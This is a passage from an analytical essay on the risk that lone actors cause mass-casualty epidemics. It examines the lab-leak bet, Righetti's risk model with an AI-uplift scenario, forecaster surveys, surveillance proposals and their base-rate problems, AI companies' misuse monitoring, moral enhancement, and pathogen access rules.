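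Pinker (2024) explained in *Betting men* that he and Rees had not written rigorous criteria for their bet because neither had expected events to be "so causally ambiguous". In 2022 they adopted a question from the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of eleven had said that the virus more likely than not came from a laboratory. The question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No", so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

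Under this rule, the outcome depended on what agencies were willing to say. Ridley, who believes in the laboratory origin, went through the list before the deadline and found that most of the agencies had taken no position. One of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. Their silence counted in Pinker's favour, though it was no evidence that the virus came from an animal. Rees and Pinker both knew this. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker, though he expected to win, put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6.

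The scientific question of where SARS-CoV-2 came from is still open. In January 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, the CIA said that a leak was the more likely explanation. ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025) reports that the agency had "low confidence" in this judgement and that its analysts had reviewed existing information and had no new intelligence. According to Fortune (2025), the Chinese embassy said the assessment had no credibility, and scientists still thought the virus had most likely passed from bats to another species and then to people at a market in Wuhan.

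A WHO advisory group reached a similar view in June 2025. The next year, 23 of its 27 original members wrote in *COVID's origins*, published in *Nature*, that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that nobody can be certain without more data. Opinion has not settled since. In August, *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026) reported that Ashish Jha, who had coordinated the Biden White House's pandemic response, now thought a laboratory leak most likely.

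#### What an accident would show about attackers

In 2021 a writer for UnHerd argued that if a "bioerror" turned out to have caused the pandemic, people should pay more attention to Rees and less to Pinker. That is reasonable advice about laboratory safety, but such an error wouldn't show that Rees was right about hostile loners.

If the virus escaped from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the people responsible were professional scientists in a well-equipped state institution, and they meant no harm. Their accident would show that an organism from a laboratory can kill millions of people, which is the D of the general formula, but not how many people want to kill on that scale or whether any of them could do it without an institute. It would not affect Pinker's argument that perpetrators are scarce, because an accident can happen without one.

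A laboratory origin would strengthen the case for worrying about insiders, because a hostile employee might release on purpose whatever a careless one with the same access can release by mistake. It would be only weak evidence about beginners or people working at home. Proof of an animal origin would mean that Pinker deserved his $400, but it would be equally weak evidence about loners, so Rees could still be right about them.

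### Filling in the numbers

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, has published the most explicit attempt to quantify the argument about lone actors. His model covers individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It leaves out other weapons, larger organisations and governments.

Righetti started with the people worldwide who could afford the work and divided them by education. He then estimated what share of each group could do the laboratory part and how many of those would try in a given year. In each of the last two columns, the second figure is for a scenario with more capable AI.

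| Group | People | Able to do the laboratory work | Would try each year, per million capable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20%, rising to 40% | 0.3, unchanged |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, rising to 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

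Righetti estimated that about 89,000 people are capable today, after allowing for those whom practical obstacles or the police would stop. He thought one release in five would "take off", killing at least 10,000 people, and that an epidemic that took off would kill around 2.5 million.

The result is a yearly chance of 0.15% that a lone actor causes an epidemic, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year (146 to 35,000). The estimate counts any epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, so the yearly chance of one that kills millions is lower than 0.15%. A chance this small can't be confirmed or refuted from the historical record.

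#### Why the figures do not multiply

Multiplying 2.5 million by 0.15% gives 3,750, not 2,000. The yearly chances that somebody in each of the three groups carries out an attack are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%. These add up to 0.5%, but Righetti's combined figure is 1%.

The main results come from 100,000 runs of the model. In each run, a computer draws a value for every input from its range and calculates the outcome. Righetti reports the median, or middle, result. A few runs combine several high values and produce enormous tolls, which raise the average a great deal but barely move the median. As a result, medians from different stages may not be consistent with each other. The 2.5 million figure seems to be an average. Its range is 100,000 to 10 million, and the median for that range would be about one million on the kind of lopsided curve Righetti used.

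Anyone weighing the risk against the cost of reducing it needs the average. If the results follow a log-normal distribution that matches Righetti's published ranges, the average yearly chance is about 0.35% and the average toll is about 8,000 deaths a year, four times the median. Most of that average comes from the minority of runs in which the risk is high.

#### Which inputs matter most

Motive is the weakest part of Righetti's model. His estimate of how many capable biology PhDs would attempt an attack each year runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, a hundredfold range. His ranges are only tenfold for the number of such PhDs and fourfold for the chance that a release spreads. The death toll of an epidemic also varies a hundredfold, and he names thePhDs' willingness and the severity of the worst epidemics as the main sources of uncertainty.

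Better records might narrow the range of estimates for motive, but perhaps not by much. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts he consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend such attacks there. If they are right, over 95% of these intentions are missing from the public record, though a ricin attack is far less demanding than one with an engineered virus. It is also uncertain how long would-be attackers would persist. Righetti assumed that about a third of those who put in a month's work would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year.

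The biology PhDs are less than 0.1% of the people in the model, but they account for most of the present risk because they are more skilled and are assumed to be more willing to attempt an attack. Righetti's reasons for the assumption were that trained biologists are more aware that such an attack is an option, and that people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. The assumption contradicts the idea that long training filters out dangerous people. If that idea is right, the model overstates the present risk from experts.

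#### The AI scenario

Righetti next asked what would happen if AI passed two tests before anyone added new safeguards. AI would pass the first if a controlled trial found that it enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to complete demanding virology work within three months. It would pass the second if a panel of security specialists rated attack plans made with AI as satisfactory. Hong and colleagues' trial of mid-2025 models tested beginners on different tasks and found no effect close to the one in the first test.

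In this scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The median toll reaches 14,000 deaths a year. The risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because most of the people added are less willing than the biologists to cause an epidemic.

Part of the rise comes from Righetti's assumption that better odds would tempt more people, which led him to double the willingness of everyone without a biology PhD. Without that doubling, the increase shrinks from about sevenfold to between four- and fivefold. This is a rough comparison made by multiplying the central values, a method too crude to estimate the risk itself. Righetti also changed two inputs for the science and engineering graduates, separately and together. The median toll stayed below 10,000 deaths a year when 10% of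 them could do the laboratory work, and below 33,000 when one capable graduate in a million was willing to try each year. With both changes, it passed 100,000. A trial that measures only skill would not detect this interaction.

#### What the reviewers thought

Six experts and five "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1%, and 0.6% in the AI scenario. The experts included Gary Ackerman and Kathleen Vogel, whose work on tacit knowledge the sceptics often cite.

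The agreement is less impressive than it looks. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft and seen his estimates, which, as he acknowledged, probably drew their answers towards his. Individuals also disagreed widely, and in several cases one person's range for an input did not overlap with another's. The medians are close together partly because high and low answers balanced out.

### What larger surveys found

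In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, though most participants did not expect AI to do so before 2030.

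The experts badly underestimated how soon AI would do well on the test. Their 1.5% estimate of the risk once that happened may not apply now, because they may have assumed that a model with such a score would also be a good laboratory teacher, which the score alone doesn't show.

A second survey suggests that many forecasters expected too much from AI in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict Hong and colleagues' results before those results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median virologist predicted that 40% of the beginners with AI would finish the three core tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 16%. The true figure was 5.2%. The virologists may have guessed higher because people who know a skill well can forget how hard it was to learn, but the sample included only 17 virologists,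 so the gap between the groups could be chance.

After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold increase in beginners' success rate would therefore only about double the risk, presumably because motive and the other obstacles would remain.

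These percentages look much like Righetti's, but the events differ:

| Estimate | Who causes it | Minimum size | Median yearly chance | With more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone actors, on purpose | 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Lone actors, on purpose | 10,000 deaths | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Any people | 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
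| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | Any people, including by accident | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The last column also assumes a different improvement in AI in each row. The estimates are not independent either, because Righetti used answers from the 2025 survey to set some of his inputs and recruited his superforecasters from its participants.

If accidents count, 0.2% or 0.3% a year may be too low. If the usual explanation of the 1977 influenza is right, it alone makes one such event in the 76 years since 1950, or about 1.3% a year. Anyone who estimates 0.3% for accidents and attacks together therefore needs a reason for the lower figure. They could reasonably argue that laboratories are safer now, or that one disputed case is too little evidence for a rate. Their estimate for deliberate attacks by lone actors must be lower than 0.3%.

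There is little evidence on which kind of forecaster to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Somebody can be good at questions that resolve within three years and still be unable to tell a yearly chance of one in 300 from one in 3,000. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' first survey disagreed by more than that tenfold difference, with a quarter of them giving 0.005% or less and another quarter giving 1% or more.

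### Are the estimates too high?

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised much higher figures in a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*. They include the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of about a one in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years. Thorstad objects that little detailed evidence supports such estimates. He argues that killing everyone is far harder than killing a great many people, because a disease has to reach remote communities and get past every public health measure, and that hardly anyone wants human extinction. He also complains that some people who give high estimates won't publish their reasons because the details could help an attacker, which leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

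Spread evenly over a century, Ord's figure is about 0.034% a year. Righetti's median for a lone-actor epidemic that kills 10,000 people or more is only four or five times higher. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because Ord also included risks from governments and from technologies that do not exist yet. But the comparison shows how likely unprecedented events would have to be for Ord's figure to be correct, so Thorstad is right to want an argument for it.

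His objection has less force against the claim that a small group might kill millions. A disease can kill that many without reaching remote islands, and its maker doesn't have to want extinction. Secrecy is a harder problem. Righetti himself withheld some of his reasoning about whether a released pathogen would spread widely, offering to share it with certain decision-makers, so readers have to take that input partly on trust. The damage is limited because he published the range for that input, and moving from one end to the other changes his answer only fourfold. Ord gives readers no comparable breakdown to test.

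The political scientist John Mueller, who has argued more broadly against alarm about terrorism, listed about twenty obstacles that a group would have to overcome to carry out a nuclear attack. He pointed out that one with an even chance at each would succeed about once in a million attempts. Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, published a model in 2006 that, with illustrative inputs, gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. Righetti cites the two as an example of experts reaching vastly different conclusions with similar models.

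Mueller's estimate depends heavily on the chance he assigns to each step. At 80% per step, a group would succeed about once in 87 attempts, and at 90% about once in eight. The steps are not independent, because a group with the money and talent to overcome one obstacle is more likely to overcome the next. A group can also sometimes repeat a step that failed. His list is still useful for correcting scenarios in which the attacker simply acquires a weapon, because anyone who uses it has to account for each stage.

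Mueller also compares terrorism with other dangers. In 2010 he and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about one in 3.5 million. They argued that regulators usually accept risks below one in a million, so most of the extra spending since 2001 was hard to justify. Critics usually reply that past averages are a poor guide to a danger with a heavy tail. *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007), from the Washington research group CSBA, accepted that some people had overstated how easily terrorists could use biological weapons, but judged it prudent, for planning, to assume that at least one group would acquire the means and the will to cause mass casualties. Without a probability, though, that assumption is consistent with almost any budget, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend.

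Righetti's estimates can be compared with the highest yearly risk of death that Mueller and Stewart would accept, which is one in a million for each person. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, his median of 2,000 deaths a year is a risk of about one in four million, which is below that limit. The average of about 8,000 deaths, inferred above from his ranges, is right at the limit. The median in the AI scenario is about one in 600,000, which is over it. Someone who accepts this limit and Righetti's inputs should therefore be fairly relaxed about lone actors if they go by the median, undecided if they go by the average, and in favour of some precautions if AI ever passes both of Righetti's tests.

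## Monitoring people

Police work normally tolerates some failure. A force that prevented 99% of planned murders would be the best in history, and few people would want a camera in every home to prevent the rest. But failure is no longer tolerable if a few people can kill millions. Suppose ten people a year tried, and each would succeed unless stopped. Stopping 99% of them would still leave one catastrophe every ten years on average, and stopping 99.9% would leave one a century. Nobody knows beforehand who the ten are, so a government that wants to do better will be tempted to watch everybody.

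The threat of punishment does not solve the problem because, as Bostrom pointed out, a few people would accept any penalty.

But the inference assumes that every attempt would work. If only one attempt in a hundred would succeed without interference, policing that stops 99% of attempts leaves one catastrophe in a thousand years. People who think, as Vogel does, that most amateurs still lack the practical skill to succeed therefore have much less reason to demand near-perfect prevention.

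### A camera round every neck

If the assumption is true and mass destruction becomes easy, Bostrom wrote, states would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. As an example of what this might involve, he described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimated that the system would take less than 1% of world output if its cost fell to about $140 per person a year, or a little over $1 trillion in total. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways such a system could be used.

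Readers often take this as a recommendation. Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what a general defence would require. The paper gives no overall verdict, and it supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority condemns.

He also suggested safeguards. Several independent bodies would have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised recording, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves investigation. Such a jury might recognise a man building a bomb, but it would be much less useful in biology, where so much of the work is dual-use.

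Bostrom's argument about timing is the most contestable part. He argued that a system like this would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Governments might therefore have to build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. The public would then have to accept the system before anyone could show that it was necessary.

### Watching the watchers

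In *The Transparent Society*, the science-fiction writer David Brin worried less about surveillance itself than about too few people controlling it. He wanted "reciprocal transparency", in which citizens can watch officials as easily as officials watch them. In a 2008 essay, *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, he compared this to a restaurant. Diners can easily eavesdrop on each other but seldom do, because others would see them doing it. If paper screens separated the tables, people could listen through them without anyone noticing.

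Brin was answering the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who objected in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that mutual disclosure works only between people of similar power. A police officer who learns your name can search databases and put you on a watch list, but you can do very little with the officer's name. Schneier therefore favoured openness for governments and privacy for ordinary people. He described a case in which a teenager arrested over a shooting secretly recorded his interrogation. The detective denied under oath that the interrogation took place, and prosecutors later indicted the detective for perjury.

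Brin replied that the powerful would also control any rule about whose secrets deserve protection. Citizens could offset their weakness by joining campaigning organisations, and courts kept siding with people arrested for filming the police. Both Brin and Schneier wanted more scrutiny of officials, but they disagreed about whether ordinary people should give up privacy in return. Schneier has the better argument on this point, because a citizen can lose a job or a home long before a court corrects a mistake.

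Neither was mainly concerned with finding a rare mass murderer. Brin did argue, in an essay listed on *David Brin's transparency page*, that ordinary citizens armed with information were the most effective defenders on September 11. He was presumably thinking of the passengers who fought the hijackers on the fourth airliner after learning by telephone what the danger was. Aum Shinrikyo's neighbours could report only a foul smell, and their complaint had no result until after the Tokyo attack. Openness can produce more such reports, but someone competent still has to follow them up.

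### Finding ten people among 100,000

When plotters are rare, even a very accurate screening system mostly flags innocent people. Suppose that 100,000 people have the relevant skill and ten of them are plotting an attack. A system that correctly classifies 99% of plotters and 99% of everyone else will flag about ten plotters and 1,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct.

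The result gets worse as the authorities screen more people without finding more plotters:

| People screened | Plotters among them | Innocent people flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300 million | 10 | 3 million | 1 in 300,000 |

Screening the 100,000 is still useful because a flagged person has about a one in 100 chance of being a plotter, compared with one in 10,000 before the screen. If an investigator needs 20 hours to clear each person, about a dozen investigators could check all the flagged people in a year. For a population of 300 million, the same work would take about 35,000 investigators.

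A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Another test with 99% accuracy, applied to the people flagged among the 100,000, would leave about ten plotters and ten innocent people. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because every test may flag an innocent researcher who works odd hours, avoids colleagues and orders unusual supplies.

The 99% figure would also be hard to establish. To be reasonably confident that a screen misses fewer than one plotter in a hundred, its designers would have to test it on about 300 known plotters and catch every one. Far fewer than 300 people have prepared an attack capable of killing millions, so the designers would have to use ordinary terrorists or poisoners instead. A system that recognises them might miss a solitary biologist.

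The right response to a flag depends on how often flags are correct. Bostrom thought a frightened government might lock up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had a more than 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. In the example, the government would imprison roughly a thousand innocent people to hold ten plotters. He also mentioned a milder policy of only keeping such suspects away from the necessary equipment and materials. Far more errors are acceptable under that policy, because wrongly denying someone access does much less harm than wrongly imprisoning them.

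### When few people have the skill

Monitoring is more practical while dangerous skills are rare, and the number of flags is only one reason. Specialists have employers, references and colleagues who know what their work normally looks like. They can also agree to checks as a condition of the job, as airline pilots do, whereas members of the public could not opt out of general monitoring. Bostrom favoured screening laboratory staff in a technology's early years, and added that this could give governments time to prepare other defences.

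People can misread warning signs. After the anthrax letters, investigators treated Bruce Ivins's late hours in the laboratory as evidence against him, but many scientists work late, so his hours would have done little to identify him before the attack. Steven Hatfill also had the sort of background expected of a suspect, and the government later cleared him.

If AI spreads the skill, the advantage of a short list disappears. In Righetti's scenario with more capable AI, the number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. A screen that wrongly flags 1% would then flag nearly 10,000 innocent people instead of 900. A large police force could perhaps manage 10,000, but nobody would know who the 981,000 were. They would be among the 220 million people whom Righetti counted as able to afford the work, most of whom have no laboratory job or supervisor. Screening all 220 million would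 produce 2.2 million false flags.

### What AI companies can see

AI also provides a new source of warning signs. A company that hosts a model receives every question people ask while learning from it, whereas learning from a textbook leaves no record of what puzzled the reader. The company can therefore look for people seeking help with an attack without first knowing who has the skill.

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024, and by October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including scammers, hackers and covert propaganda campaigns. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it reported a campaign that had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic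 banned the accounts in both cases, but only after the intruders had got into some of their victims' systems. A late ban can still protect a thief's next victim, but it would do little good after somebody had released a contagious disease.

Both companies also say that they monitor for biological misuse, and OpenAI said in June 2025 that it might notify the police in the worst cases. It is hard to decide which cases those are. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June because of violent content, but had not told the police because it did not think the account showed a credible and imminent threat. It later changed its criteria for referrals. The company had flagged the account among many others, so its importance was harder to see then than it is in hindsight. Some of the other accounts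 presumably belonged to novelists or to angry people who would never hurt anyone, and under looser criteria the company would report more of those people to the police.

Outsiders cannot check much of what the companies report. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they withhold details of their detection methods that could help people evade them. An outsider usually cannot confirm who was behind an account. Anthropic publishes totals for banned accounts and successful appeals, but the totals do not show how many bans were mistaken, because innocent people may not bother to appeal. An independent auditor could examine a sample of flagged accounts and estimate how many were harmless. No company can count the plotters it failed to notice, and estimating their number would be much harder for an auditor, because a random sample of unflagged accounts would almost certainly contain none.

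### What monitoring could cost

Bostrom acknowledged that better surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and help an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of living. People who thought everything they said was recorded might become guarded and conventional. He quoted the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that even a scrupulously run system of cameras in homes "would be difficult to dismantle" and could later fall into the wrong hands.

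His reply was that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, and governments did expand surveillance hurriedly after September 11. But a calm government can't guarantee that a later one will keep the safeguards, and a system that already covers everybody would give a frightened successor much more surveillance power. The Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance* records a further objection from Brin, who thought the best reason to oppose Big Brother is that such systems are "stupid", because people at the top who hear no criticism don't find out about their own mistakes.

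False alarms would also harm research. If a yearly screen flags 1% of innocent scientists at random, nearly one in ten will be flagged at least once within a decade. If a flag means suspension, some scientists will leave the field or avoid work on dangerous diseases, including people who would develop vaccines against an attack. A short conversation with a safety officer would do less damage but might also identify fewer real threats.

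Strict rules in one country can also push work into another. Rees said in 2006 that stem-cell researchers were already moving to more permissive places. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, Rees (2019) compared rules on biotechnology to drug and tax laws, which nobody manages to enforce everywhere. He expected the growing power of individuals to "aggravate the tension between freedom, privacy, and security" but offered no way to resolve it.

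Bostrom argued that every country would have to take part. He wrote that if one release could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters terrorists. This follows from his assumptions, but it would require an authority powerful enough to overrule well-governed democracies.

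Such an authority might itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom conceded that if a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, political progress might end for good, because the government could ban the experiments that would show people a better way. A permanent tyranny could count as an existential risk under the definition he and Ćirković had used, which covers more than extinction. Governments also have a far worse record of mass killing than small groups do.

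Even a small added risk of totalitarianism could cancel the benefit of total surveillance. If surveillance removed a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack that kills five million people, it would save an average of 5,000 lives a year. If it also added a 0.02% yearly chance of a regime that kills 25 million, the expected number of lives saved would be zero, and everyone would still have lost privacy. Nobody knows either probability. Bostrom replied that the case for surveillance grows with the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. If destroying a city became as easy as he imagined, most people would probably agree with him. Current estimates of the risk from lone actors provide much stronger support for monitoring the staff of certain laboratories than for monitoring everyone.

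### Changing what people want

Reducing the wish to kill would avoid some of these problems, because governments would not have to identify the people who might have it. Wright argued in The Wilson Quarterly that American foreign policy had once needed only to make other governments like or fear the United States. Since some major threats no longer come through governments, he thought policymakers now had to care about how ordinary people abroad lived and whether they felt exploited. As long as attempts are rare, having fewer hateful people would lower the risk roughly in proportion. Neither this nor any other measure can promise the near-perfect prevention that "one is too many" seems to require.

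The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu wanted to change people more directly. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) summarised their argument from three years earlier that human moral instincts developed in small societies with simple tools, and do not suit a world in which millions of people may soon be able to destroy life on Earth. They thought education would probably not be enough, so they called for research into genetic and other biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They admitted that effective methods were probably a long way off, but thought that if safe ones ever appeared, everyone should have to use them.

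John Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, objected that this plan might still leave a few dangerous people. Persson and Savulescu feared that a handful of malevolent people could cause a disaster, yet treating the whole population would at best reduce malevolence. Kinder people would not necessarily be more competent either, and Rees had warned about mistakes as well as terrorism. Harris also valued the freedom to do wrong, because he thought goodness would be worthless without it. He trusted education and faster science more, partly because people die every day that medical discoveries are delayed.

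Persson and Savulescu answered that they wanted moral and scientific progress together and had never asked anyone to stop research. They denied that enhancement would turn people into robots. They argued that a morally enhanced person would act for the same reasons as someone who is naturally good, and that we do not usually consider good people less free.

They also disagreed about whether it is easier to do harm than good. Harris pointed to vaccines, and to the passenger who in 2009 helped save about 290 people by tackling a man with a bomb on a flight to Detroit. Persson and Savulescu replied that such chances are rare, whereas nearly any driver could kill several people on any day. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year worldwide campaign, and they thought that spreading it on purpose would be much quicker. They were right that harm is usually easier for an individual, but the point applies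 less to whole societies, which can prepare defences long before they need them.

A treatment that halved the number of attacks would still be valuable, though Harris's point about the remaining few is a good answer to anyone who promises safety. The bigger difficulty is compulsion, because the people who most needed the treatment would have the strongest reasons to refuse it. The state would have to find them, which is also the problem with monitoring. Such a treatment might also reduce the variety of human personalities, which Rees worried about losing. He asked in 2006 whether humanity could protect civilisation without sacrificing "its diversity and individualism", since the range of personalities that includes dangerous loners also includes many people who are merely unusual.

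Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, found the debate over moral bioenhancement extremely polarised, with no consensus on any important part of it. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defended the "God Machine", a thought experiment that again involves surveillance. The machine is a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only those to commit atrocities. They argued that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting the victims would justify the freedom it took away. That may be true if the machine makes no mistakes, but if it misjudged one person in a million each year, it would wrongly intervene in the minds of about 8,000 people worldwide.

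## Controlling access to materials, findings and AI models

Access control keeps dangerous things from everyone who lacks a good reason to have them, so unlike monitoring, it works without identifying the few people who want to cause mass harm. It lowers N, the number of capable actors in the earlier formula. In the earlier example, 100,000 capable people meant a 9.5% yearly chance that somebody would try. If controls cut that number to 10,000, the chance falls to 1%.

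The 10,000 who keep their access may still include someone hostile, so access control cannot replace screening laboratory staff. It also works only if attackers need the controlled item, cannot make it themselves and have few other places to get it. Weapons-grade nuclear material meets these conditions well, but the glass, metal and batteries in Bostrom's "easy nukes" would not. Most of what worries people in biology and computing lies somewhere in between.

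### Giving up research

The most thorough way to deny people a technology is never to develop it, which Joy called relinquishment. He thought verifying it would be difficult but possible, and harder where forbidden work looked more like legitimate work. Governments could keep nuclear weapons research inside national laboratories, and other countries could detect a test by its radioactivity. Genetic engineering has neither advantage, because companies do it for ordinary commercial reasons.

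Joy therefore expected that a system like the one for biological weapons would be needed, but "on an unprecedented scale". It would cover computer networks as well as laboratories and include new protection for trade secrets. He wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so seriously harmed them. He also foresaw strong resistance from people who would lose privacy and freedom of action.

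The biological weapons convention was a weaker model than Joy suggested. It has no inspection system, and negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. American officials thought inspections would expose commercial secrets without catching violators. Governments that could not agree on inspections for weapons they had all renounced were unlikely to accept much broader inspections of a profitable industry. Any country or company that gave up the work on its own would also have lost ground to its competitors. These obstacles and the medical benefits that Kurzweil stressed probably explain why so few people took up Joy's proposal.

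Narrower proposals to give up a technology have done better. In December 2024, 38 scientists urged in *Science* that nobody create "mirror life", microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, because it might threaten all other life. Some of the 38 had hoped to work towards it. Nobody had made such a microbe and no industry depended on one, so there was fairly little to lose by giving it up. Scientists still disagree about a ban.

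The US government has applied the same idea to gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as spreading more easily. The Obama administration paused some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014, and a review framework followed in 2017 (Reason, 2025). In July 2026 the White House banned federal funding for the kinds of gain-of-function research it considers dangerous. In its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH calls this the first explicit prohibition of such work.

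According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the ban covers experiments that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seek, achieve or substantially risk one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or a vaccine less effective. Earlier rules applied to a list of pathogens, but this one can apply to any. Scientists and their institutions must attest that a project does not fall under the ban, and a single independent board reviews doubtful cases for all federal agencies. The ban does not cover private research, and extending it would require a new law. Purely computational work also stays legal and fundable unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

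It is too early to know how the ban will affect safety, but some of its drawbacks are already visible. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, counts 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 and have not allowed to resume, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a rule about pandemics. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the wording was so unclear that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM (2026)) objected that the broad definitions would impede the country's response to outbreaks. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's official summary, denies that the policy is meant to impede basic research or the development of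 vaccines and treatments.

Whether a ban would save lives overall depends heavily on which projects it stops, as a rough calculation shows. If the 1977 influenza came from an accident, its 700,000 deaths average out at about 9,000 a year since 1950. A ban that halved that risk would save about 4,600 lives a year. Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year, so if the ban slowed research enough to raise that number by 0.4%, it would cause more deaths than it prevented. This calculation leaves out the possibility of a far worse accident, which is the best argument for a ban. But a narrower ban could achieve most of the same reduction in that risk without stopping work on tuberculosis.

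### Dangerous pathogens

Before 2001, American law mainly regulated the shipping of dangerous pathogens. Congress had introduced those rules in 1996, after a man with links to a white-supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by post. A laboratory that kept a dangerous pathogen without shipping it did not have to tell the government.

After the anthrax letters, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose. It also barred some people, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction, from handling the agents on an official list. A 2002 law required every laboratory with a listed agent to register, secure it and send the names of staff with access to the FBI for a background check. The list has about 60 pathogens and toxins. The rules cover a few hundred laboratories and about 10,000 people, whether or not they receive federal money.

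The FBI check mostly covers facts on record, such as convictions, so it would not have excluded Bruce Ivins. After the Justice Department named him as the sender of the anthrax letters, the government added ongoing suitability assessments for staff who work with the most dangerous agents, so access control for these staff has partly become monitoring again.

No known attacker since 2002 has used an agent stolen from a registered laboratory. That is weak evidence that the rules work, since such thefts were rare before. The rules also depend on registered laboratories making no mistakes. In 2015 the Defense Department found that an army facility in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax that it believed was dead. Nobody fell ill, but nearly 200 laboratories had received a listed agent without knowing it.

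The rules made research more expensive. Dias and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010, compared work on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. Scientists published more papers because they had much more funding, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much. Some of that increase may have come from the rapid increase in funding rather than the paperwork, because new laboratories take time to produce results. Even so, a control that doubles the cost of vaccine research has to prevent a good deal of harm to be worthwhile.

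### Findings

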